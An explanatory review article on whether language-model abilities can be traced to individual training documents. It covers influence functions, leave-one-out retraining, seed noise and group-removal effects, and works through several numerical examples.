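# Whether emergent capabilities of language models can be attributed to individual training documents

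## The question and the terms it needs

Training-data attribution is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to trace a trained model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. An attribution method takes one behaviour, such as the probability the model gives to a certain answer, and assigns each training example a number for its effect on that behaviour. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text, so its training examples include web pages, books and code files.

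Some behaviours look easy to trace. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) got OpenAI's GPT-2 to print a real person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. They recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, including strings that occur in only one training document. A model can't work out a stranger's phone number from a general rule, so if only one page in the corpus contains the number, the model very plausibly got it from that page.

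Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and a fifth review with no label, and the model supplies the right label. The training corpus need not contain the fifth review. It contains many reviews, star ratings, lists and question-and-answer pages, but none of them is an obvious candidate for the page that taught the model to do this. The question is whether attribution scores mean anything for this kind of ability.

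Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the review-labelling behaviour its usual names, few-shot learning or in-context learning. The model sees a few demonstrations of a task in its prompt, typically 10 to 100 in their tests, and continues the pattern with no change to its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They meant the terms to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. This matters for attribution because, if the model recognises the task, one could look for documents that contain it. If the model instead runs a general procedure for continuing patterns, the source would be whatever text, on any subject, made that procedure useful during training.

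### Emergence and the choice of metric

Few-shot learning is also the standard example of an emergent capability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion. The term also covers abilities that appear partway through the training of a single model, at a later checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). In both uses, nobody trained the model for the task directly. Wei and colleagues describe their few-shot tasks as "not explicitly included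 in pre-training".

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump mostly comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the grader gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, the model earns credit with probability p^L. For a five-token answer, as p rises with model size from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, exact-match accuracy goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks on a chart like an ability appearing suddenly. The expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored fixed GPT-3 outputs on arithmetic by the number of token edits needed to correct them, they found gradual improvement instead of a sharp jump. With a larger test set, they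 also found that even the small models did better than chance. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier annotators had marked in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests.

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text) improved at scales where accuracy stayed flat. They still thought that missing partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues explain at least some of those jumps by noting that multiple-choice grading is also a step function. LaMDA's jumps under that grading disappeared when they used the Brier score, a squared error on the predicted probabilities. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models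 from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the Brier score to checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams and still found that performance improved only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures during training. These studies plot different models against different things (parameters, loss, training time), so none refutes another outright, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. The metric explanation seems to cover most of the published cases, but probably not all.

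The choice of metric matters for attribution because removing one document out of many millions usually changes the probability of an answer by a minute amount. A right-or-wrong grade changes only if the model was already very close to the threshold between the two, so almost every document would get a score of exactly zero. The loss changes with any shift in that probability, however small.

Averaging over many answers does not fully fix the problem with accuracy either. In the five-token example, the same small gain in p raises exact-match accuracy about 13 times as much when p is 0.95 as when p is 0.5, because the slope of p^5 is 5p^4. A document's share of the credit for "the ability to add" would then depend mainly on how much the model had already learned from the rest of the corpus. Attribution methods therefore mostly use the loss or a similar smooth quantity, and researchers must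 separately show that the loss on some set of prompts is a good proxy for the ability they care about.

### The effect of one document

The quantity that most methods try to estimate is the leave-one-out effect: the change in a behaviour when one trains the model again without one example. Write z for the document, q for the test prompt with its correct answer, θ for the weights after ordinary training and θ′ for the weights after training without z. With L(q, θ) as the loss on q, the leave-one-out effect of z is

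L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ).

A positive value means that the loss goes up when z is missing, so z was helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to the statistics of outliers in linear regression, where one can fit n models, each missing one of the n data points, and compare them. Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document in its corpus.

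Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an old statistical shortcut to modern machine learning. An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model, with no retraining. The derivation starts from the average loss over the training set,

R(θ) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)].

Training has found the weights θ that minimize R, so ∇R(θ) = 0, where the gradient ∇R is the vector of R's slopes with respect to each weight.

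If document z has a small extra weight ε, training minimises R + εL(z, ·). Setting ε = −1/n cancels z's term in the average, which amounts to deleting z.

The lowest point now moves by some small amount Δ, and at the new lowest point the gradient must again be zero. To first order, the gradient there equals the old gradient, plus the curvature times the move, plus the push from the extra weight:

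0 ≈ ∇R(θ) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ).

H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves upward in each direction around the minimum. The first term is zero, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

Last comes the chain rule. If the weights move by Δ, the loss on the test prompt changes by about ∇L(q, θ)ᵀΔ, where ᵀ means that one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up. Dividing by ε gives the influence function,

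I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

and putting ε = −1/n gives the estimated leave-one-out effect, −I(z, q)/n. In words, z matters for q when the two pull the weights along related directions, and it matters more where the other training data offer little resistance. That resistance is what H⁻¹ measures, and it is the reason why influence differs from plain similarity between two texts.

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the shortcut is. When θ is fitted by least squares to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, it equals their mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, a true shift of −1.5. With half the squared error as the loss, H equals 1 and the formula gives (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2. The estimate has the right direction but is somewhat too small, and the gap closes as the number of data points grows.

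The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, that R is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point and an invertible Hessian), and that the change is small. Neural networks break several of these conditions, and the consequences depend on the network. Koh and Liang left open how to handle removing a whole subpopulation of the data, because the method relies on the model not changing much.

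### Checking scores against retrained models

Because the influence function is a first-order estimate, its prediction for a group of documents is the sum of their individual scores. Most other attribution methods are also additive. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, used this property to design a test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). One trains a model on each of several random subsets of the training data, records the behaviour of interest, and adds up the attribution scores of the documents in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the recorded behaviour and these sums across subsets, averaged over many test prompts.

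This made-up example uses four documents, which a method scores A = 3, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0, and four subsets of two documents each. The log-probabilities are for the correct answer, so higher is better.

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 | −1.4 | 3 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | −1.2 | 2 |
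| C, D | 1 | 4 | −2.0 | 4 |

The method swapped the two middle subsets, so the rank correlation is 0.8. The LDS depends only on rank order, so it would still be 0.8 if all the method's scores were a hundred times too large. The LDS also tests predictions about random halves of the data, so a high LDS is only indirect evidence about any one document.

Computing the score also requires training many models, which Park and colleagues estimate at 100 to 500. Two runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the variance in a model's output caused by the seed with the variance caused by changing the training subset. The median ratio of seed variance to subset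 variance was 0.39 for GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia text and 3.43 for a small image classifier, so the seed affected the classifier's output more than the choice of training data did. At a ratio of 3.43, by their formula for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, a flawless attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one model trained per subset, and about 0.77 with five. A low score can therefore reflect noisy retraining as well as bad attributions.

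### Models with open corpora

Searching the corpus, computing a gradient for each document, and retraining with something left out all require the training data, so an outsider cannot do any of them with a closed model. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training set, for example, and Carlini and colleagues had to ask OpenAI to confirm their matches to it.

Two families of models make these checks possible. *Pythia* (2023) presents a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI, all trained on public data in the same order. Researchers can match each checkpoint to the exact text used in training up to that point. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes 16 models in eight sizes, each trained for 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, with a checkpoint every thousand steps and extra ones near the start. A researcher can see when an ability appears, look up the text the model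 had just been trained on, and restart training from before that point with different text. However, the 2024 study left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints and data order might not match.

The other family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMo* (2024) came with its full corpus, Dolma, more than 500 checkpoints and tools for inspecting which data each training step used. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended this to models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and *Olmo 3* (2025) added new models at 7 and 32 billion. All of these are much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which limits what they can show about the largest systems. This limit is less severe than it seems because, as Wei and colleagues point out, better training data can make an ability emerge at a smaller scale.

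### Three readings of "attributable"

People who ask whether an ability can be attributed to training documents may have different claims in mind, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others.

The strongest claim is that one document was necessary, meaning that the model would lack the behaviour without it. A large leave-one-out effect would show this. The claim is most plausible for something like a phone number found on a single page, but even there it can easily fail. If a second page has the same number, deleting either page alone may change nothing, while deleting both leaves the model no way to learn the number. Finding a page that contains the text therefore does not show that the model needed that page.

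A weaker claim is that each document has a stable share. No single document is indispensable, but each makes a non-zero contribution of about the same size regardless of the seed or the rest of the corpus. Influence scores are most naturally read as shares of this sort, but adding them up makes sense only to the extent that interactions are small. An interaction is the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. The two pages with the phone number interact strongly, since each has an effect near zero but together they have a large one. Seed noise is another difficulty, because a share that changes sign from run to run reflects the run more than the document.

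Researchers can also attribute a capability to a describable set of documents, such as all pages that repeat some sequence of words. The description must pick out less than the whole corpus, which is trivially responsible for everything. It must also help a reader find similar texts in another corpus, which "the documents that scored highest" does not. The natural test is to remove the set, retrain, and compare the result with a run that lost the same number of documents at random. Few-shot learning could pass this test even if no single document in the set had an effect distinguishable from a change of seed.

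## Influence scores checked against retraining in small networks

Retraining a small network takes little compute, so researchers can delete one example, retrain, and check whether the influence score predicted the change. Koh and Liang did this for an image classifier with 2,600 weights and found that the predicted and actual changes matched well. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested many more networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* and found that the two often don't match. Much of the later scepticism about influence functions stems from their experiments.

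### From Iris to ImageNet

Their smallest test trained a network on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, to classify three species. The network had so few weights that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They trained it for 60,000 steps, chose the test flower with the highest loss, and deleted influential training flowers one at a time. After each deletion they trained for another 7,500 steps, starting from the weights they already had. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

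The correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 for a network with one hidden layer of five units trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without weight decay. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, with a considerable drop by eight layers. Stronger weight decay partly reversed these declines. In one deeper network, raising the penalty from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

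The tests on larger networks used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Each figure below is a Spearman correlation for the test image with the highest loss, calculated over the 40 training images with the highest scores. The networks generally get deeper and larger from top to bottom.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
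|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The decline with size is fairly clear, but weight decay helps less reliably than it appeared to on Iris, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each cell in the table is also based on one test image and 40 deletions. Two unrelated lists of 40 numbers can easily correlate at 0.2 or 0.3 by chance, so the smaller differences between cells mean little.

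In the small convolutional network with weight decay, the correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92. It fell sharply when Basu and colleagues deleted training images from the 30th percentile of scores instead of the top. A method can therefore identify a few important examples and still rank the rest almost at random.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs and a network of 25.5 million weights, the correlations between influence scores and retraining results were below 0.15 for two test images. The researchers doubted that retraining was a reliable check in this case. When they trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could hide the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million.

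### Where the estimate goes wrong

The formula from the previous section contains H⁻¹, the inverse of the curvature of the average loss, which causes problems when some directions in weight space are almost flat. If the curvature in some direction is 0.0001, the inverse multiplies that direction's contribution to the score by 10,000. If the curvature is negative, the contribution gets the wrong sign. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to every curvature. With λ = 0.001, the multiplier in the flat direction falls from 10,000 to about 900, and with λ = 0.01 it falls to about 100. The researcher chooses λ, so the score depends partly on a setting that doesn't come from the data.

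Damping removes negative curvature only if λ is large enough. Many implementations therefore also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. This matrix has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

The derivation also assumed that training had reached a minimum, but in practice people stop earlier, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. If they then delete an example and resume training, the weights move mainly because training had not finished. This probably explains the ImageNet drift.

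Even after training finishes, a large network usually has many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and retraining may find a different one. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and two training examples. One example requires a + b = 4 and the other requires a = 3, so training on both gives a = 3, b = 1. Deleting the second example and retraining from these weights, a warm start, changes nothing, because they still fit the first example perfectly. Retraining from zero, a cold start, raises both weights equally and stops at a = 2, b = 2. For a test question whose answer is a, deleting the example therefore changes the answer by 1 with a cold start and by 0 with a warm start. The influence function also gives zero, because the loss gradient of a perfectly fitted example is zero.

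The formula also extrapolates linearly, assuming that the slope and curvature at the trained weights hold all the way to the new weights. On Iris, Basu and colleagues compared the predicted and actual sizes of the weight changes and found a particularly large gap in networks with more than five layers, where the curvature was also higher. In larger networks, the matrix can't be inverted exactly, and approximate solvers add their own error. On Iris this error was small, though it grew with depth.

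### What the scores approximate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of these problems contributes. They went from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

- the warm-start gap, from starting at the trained weights instead of the original initialisation
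- the proximity gap, from damping, which amounts to a penalty for moving away from the trained weights
- the non-convergence gap, from leaving out the extra learning that continued training would bring
- the linearisation error, from the straight-line approximation
- the solver error, from inverting the matrix approximately

They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each step. The three gaps outweighed the two errors in every kind of network they tried, including a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text. For most networks, the errors were at least ten times smaller. In the transformer, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

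This led them to a new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θ be the weights of the trained model, finished or not. The PBRF is the set of weights φ that minimises

(1/n) · [D₁(φ, θ) + … + Dₙ(φ, θ)] − (1/n) · L(z, φ) + (λ/2) · ‖φ − θ‖².

Each D measures how far the outputs on one training example have moved from the trained model's outputs. It is a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance built from the loss function. For squared error, it is the squared difference. The middle term favors weights that do worse on the document z. The last term, which comes from damping, keeps the weights close to where they were. Without the middle term, the best choice is φ = θ, so the trained model is optimal by construction and leftover learning cannot interfere.

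The agreement with this target is much better than with retraining. These are Spearman correlations between the influence estimates and three versions of the "true" change in test loss on MNIST:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
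| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Four of the five cold-start correlations are lower than every correlation in the earlier table, partly because the earlier experiments used warm starts and deleted the highest-scoring examples, while Bae and colleagues deleted random ones. They conclude that influence functions are accurate for a different question from the one people had assumed. They also consider the PBRF good enough for finding mislabelled examples. This is plausible, since that task only requires identifying the examples that the trained model has difficulty fitting.

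The PBRF is less helpful for explaining where an ability came from, because it describes a small adjustment to a finished model that already has the ability. It can't show whether a model that never saw the document would have learned the same thing from other documents, which is what the leave-one-out effect is supposed to measure.

### Doubts about the tests

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting and found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation, although the largest curvature rose with size, as in the original. Bae and colleagues had not seen a strong relationship with depth either. Repeating the experiment was an improvement, but Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer. Fitting the last layer of an ordinary classifier while the others stay fixed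 is a convex problem, so this may have removed the difficulty that extra depth creates. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found a significant correlation only for the smallest network.

Their criticism of the procedure is stronger than their replication. They show two sets of predictions that each have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the actual changes. In one set, the predictions nearly match the actual changes apart from scale, while in the other they differ greatly. They also tracked the test loss during warm-start retraining. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the model had left its original minimum. If so, warm-start retraining doesn't measure the small local change that the formula describes.

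The scores can also change from one model to the next. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small classifiers on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They then retrained with a different initialisation, data order or batch size (the number of examples per training step) and compared the two models' scores for the same images. The table gives average Spearman correlations, with four seeds for each comparison.

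| Method | Initialisation | Data order | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.116 |
| Influence functions | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.010 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.704 |

The gradient dot product, which is the influence formula without H⁻¹, was far more stable, as were scores that follow the training path. But a stable method can still be inaccurate. A method that always returned the same hundred images would be perfectly stable and possibly useless, and in a test on finding deliberately poisoned training examples, the most stable methods did worst.

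The first row is more surprising. Leave-one-out retraining was supposed to supply the correct answer, but its rankings hardly matched each other under different initialisations. The top tenths of two such rankings overlapped by about 19%, against 10% for random lists. Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out is not a gold standard and proposed averaging scores over several models, which made all the methods more stable.

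### One removal against the noise of training

Zeros and ones are easy to tell apart, so deleting one of 1,000 images probably changes the model very little, and most of the difference after a single retraining is chance. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this randomness by treating each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, which the dataset and training procedure determine. Deleting an example shifts that distribution slightly. It is then natural to define the leave-one-out effect as the shift in the mean, and a single retraining gives a very noisy measurement of it.

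As with the LDS, seed noise lowers the expected correlation for even a flawless method, and for single deletions the correlation can fall almost to zero. If the standard deviation of the noise is 20 times the spread of the true mean shifts, the expected correlation is 1/√(1 + 20²), or about 0.05, with one retraining per example, and about 0.71 with 400. A method's scores can therefore contain real signal even when the measured correlation is near zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well.

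The mean can also miss part of a data point's effect. In a one-dimensional regression task, they found a point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss. If one differentiates through every training step and continues training with shrinking steps towards a local minimum, the result approaches the influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. This removes the objection about convexity but still requires long training, so it doesn't show that the formula holds for a model whose training stopped early.

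In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) define a document's influence by how easily a hypothesis test could tell, from a trained model's loss, whether the document was in the training data. The document has influence μ if telling the two cases apart is as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. In the simplest case, μ is the shift in the loss measured in units of seed noise. They argue that this single number is enough because training consists of so many small steps that a version of the central limit theorem applies.

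Measuring μ directly takes hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from one run. At intervals during training, it compares the gradient of the test example with the gradients of random batches that include the document and batches that don't. In a test of the algorithm, 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden were added to a fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, against 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Relative to their size, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less than those of LESS across three seeds. However, finding planted examples is easier than predicting how a retrained model would behave. f-INE also reports the most extreme μ over all possible thresholds, which could exaggerate weak influences.

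Because μ is an effect size, it gives the number of runs one would need. Train k models with the document and k without it, each with its own seed. If σ is the standard deviation of the test loss across seeds, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5% significance level, the shift must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for k gives

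k ≈ 2 · 2.8² / μ² ≈ 15.7 / μ².

Suppose the test loss varies by 0.02 between seeds and removing the document raises its mean by 0.002. Then μ = 0.1, and one needs about 1,570 runs with the document and as many without. An effect as large as the seed noise (μ = 1) needs only 16 of each, while μ = 0.01 needs 157,000. Using the same seed for both versions helps only to the extent that the two runs stay close.

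The figure of 1,570 applies to testing one document chosen in advance. Testing a million documents at the 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives, and a threshold strict enough to prevent them raises the number required to about 7,900.

### Objections that still apply

The older figures for depth and width come from small image classifiers, and later work disputes the pattern, so they are a poor basis for predictions about current language models. The objection to the original formula still holds. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is undefined for modern networks because H is singular or has negative curvature. It uses the damped Gauss-Newton version instead and justifies it with the PBRF. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) made the same choice for language models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside*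 (2026) still presents the PBRF as the remedy for the formula's poor performance. These repairs give the score a clear meaning but don't establish whether it predicts the result of training from scratch.

Seed noise makes the effect of a single document harder to detect as the corpus grows. Epifano and colleagues point out that deleting one example changes its weight in the average loss by 1/n, which is about 0.007 for Iris and 0.00002 for MNIST. If the effect shrinks in proportion and the seed noise stays the same, doubling the corpus quadruples the number of runs needed to detect one document. With corpora of many millions of documents, checking a typical document's score by retraining is impractical.

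The effects of larger removals are easier to detect. If the effects of ten documents with μ = 0.1 each added up, removing all ten would give μ = 1, and 16 runs of each version would be enough. After the ImageNet result, Basu and colleagues had suggested that reliable checks in large models might have to use groups of examples.

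## Removing groups of training examples

Researchers usually estimate the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up its members' influence scores, so they can compute one score per document and reuse it for any group. The sum is accurate only if the documents' effects don't interact much, but the groups people care about often consist of similar documents, whose effects do interact.

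### Where the sum comes from

Suppose one removes a group S from n training examples. The derivation for one document carries over if every member of S gets the extra weight ε = −1/n. The weights then move by

δ ≈ (1/n) · Σ uᵢ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ)

and the sum runs over the members of S. Removing zᵢ alone moves the weights by about uᵢ/n, so the group's shift is the sum of the separate shifts. The chain rule multiplies this shift by the slope of the test loss, and the result is again a sum.

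Each of these steps ignores one kind of interaction between documents. The first uses the same H for every group, although removing a document also removes the curvature it contributed, which leaves the weights freer to move. The second uses the slope of the test loss at the original weights, although that slope changes as the weights move. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that additivity is a consequence of the first-order approximation, not a property of retraining.

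### Good rankings, wrong sizes

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested these sums in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used logistic regression, a classifier whose convex loss avoids the problem of multiple minima. Their five datasets had 1,800 to 55,000 examples and covered hospital readmission, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and chemicals that may cause diseases. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples, and retrained the model without each group.

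Some groups were drawn at random from all classes or from a single class. Others contained examples with similar values of one feature, similar features overall or similar gradients. The rest contained examples whose scores for a test example were all strongly positive or all strongly negative. Koh and colleagues chose coherent groups to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible.

The sums still ranked the groups well. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects on a test prediction, the test loss and the loss on the removed examples was between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted effects were often far off in size and were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The results for groups that arose naturally were mixed. The correlation was 1 when each group contained the chemical and disease examples that one automatic rule had labelled, but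 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text, when each group contained the sentence pairs that one crowdworker had written.

These sums can therefore show which of many groups matters most, but not how much worse the model would do without it. Koh and colleagues proved that the sums do not always rank groups well, and left open whether they do for neural networks.

### Removing examples also removes curvature

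The proof compares the influence estimate with a Newton step, which replaces H with the curvature that remains after the removal. The Newton step is exact for squared error, and it came very close to the actual effect on most of the datasets tested. But it requires a separate matrix inversion for every group.

The difference between the two estimates is easiest to see when the group consists of k identical copies of one example. If s is the influence score of one copy for a test prediction, the Newton step gives

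effect = k·s / (1 − k·h).

The number h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its direction that one copy supplies. With h = 0.05, removing one copy has 1.05 times the effect predicted by its score. Removing ten copies has twice the effect predicted by summing their scores, and removing eighteen has ten times the predicted effect, because little curvature remains in that direction. Adding k copies changes the denominator to 1 + k·h, so adding ten has only two-thirds of the predicted effect.

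Differences in leverage between groups can change their order. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data where the correlation was low even though each group consisted of copies of a single example. In another artificial dataset, the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposed a correction that requires little computation. It replaces each example's influence score with the Newton estimate for removing that example alone, which in logistic regression means dividing the score by 1 − h. The rescaled scores can still be summed to estimate the effect of removing a group, so a researcher needs only one score per example. In tests on images, emails and sound recordings, with 0.1% to 5% of the training data removed, the rescaled sums were mostly close to the true effects, while the ordinary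 sums were typically too small.

This also helps explain why Koh and colleagues found that the ordinary scores ranked groups well. If most examples have similar leverage, their ordinary scores are all too small by about the same factor, which leaves the order unchanged. In a task with photographs of cats and dogs, the factor depended on how the groups were chosen, and the sums of the ordinary scores ranked the groups wrongly.

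However, rescaling corrects each example's influence only for that example's own curvature. For ten duplicates with h = 0.05, it multiplies the sum by 1.05, whereas the Newton step multiplies it by 2. Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy guarantee assumes that different examples act in nearly perpendicular directions, but near-duplicates act in nearly the same direction.

The same two researchers then worked out how fast the errors grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyse logistic regression with n examples and d random features, where d and the number of removed examples k are both much smaller than √n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are the average errors in the weights for a random group:

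- Newton step: kd/n²
- gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate: (k^(3/2)·d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)·d^(3/2))/n²

If there are 100 times as many features as removed examples, the gap is about ten times the Newton error, so the outdated curvature causes nearly all of the error in the influence estimate. For the worst group, both expressions contain a k² term, and the Newton step loses its clear advantage once k is much larger than d.

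Another way to correct the weight shift is to expand it to second order in ε. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) did this in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* by adding a term that depends on how the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole dataset. The term grows with the fraction of the data in the group. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, it improved the correlation with retraining by over 55% when they removed half of the images, but made little difference for small random groups. For a network with two hidden layers, neither the plain sums nor the corrected ones correlated significantly with retraining.

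### The pairwise interaction term

Even if the weight shifts from removing each document add up exactly, the changes in loss may not. Suppose a model has one weight, θ = 0.1, and the test loss is θ². Two training documents are near-duplicates, and removing either one raises θ by 0.1, which increases the loss by 0.03. Removing both raises θ by 0.2 and increases the loss by 0.08, which is more than the 0.06 predicted by adding the separate increases.

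| Estimate for removing both | Calculation | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of first-order scores | 2 × (0.2 × 0.1) | 0.04 |
| Sum of exact single removals | 2 × (0.2² − 0.1²) | 0.06 |
| True joint effect | 0.3² − 0.1² | 0.08 |

The 0.2 in the first row is the slope of θ² at θ = 0.1. Half of the missing 0.04 comes from approximating the effect of each single removal with a straight line. The other half comes from an interaction between the documents, which would remain even if one retrained the model without each document in turn and added up the effects.

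Heo and colleagues recover both halves by keeping one more term in the expansion of the test loss. If H_q is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, then

L(q, θ + δ) − L(q, θ) ≈ ∇L(q, θ)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_q δ.

Substituting δ = (1/n) · Σ uᵢ gives their interaction-aware influence function,

(1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(q, θ)ᵀuᵢ + (1/2n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀH_q uⱼ.

The first part is the usual sum of scores. The second part contains a term for every ordered pair of documents in the group, including each document paired with itself. In the example, H_q is 2 and each uᵢ/n is 0.1, so each of the four terms contributes ½ × 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The two self-pairs raise the estimate from 0.04 to 0.06, and the two cross-pairs raise it to 0.08. This estimate is exact because the third derivative of θ² is zero.

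Adding documents instead of removing them reverses the sign of only the first-order term. Adding another copy of each document would lower θ by 0.1 per copy, from 0.1 to −0.1, and leave the loss unchanged. The first-order scores predict that the loss will fall by 0.04, while the second-order formula gives a change of −0.04 + 0.04 = 0.

Summing the scores of redundant documents that help the model therefore underestimates the effect of removing them and overestimates the effect of adding them. This is because each further removal happens where the loss is steeper, and each further addition happens where it is flatter or already rising. The drop in curvature described above pushes the error in the same direction. If two near-duplicates are harmful, the sum exaggerates the benefit of removing them, which fits the exception that Koh and colleagues found.

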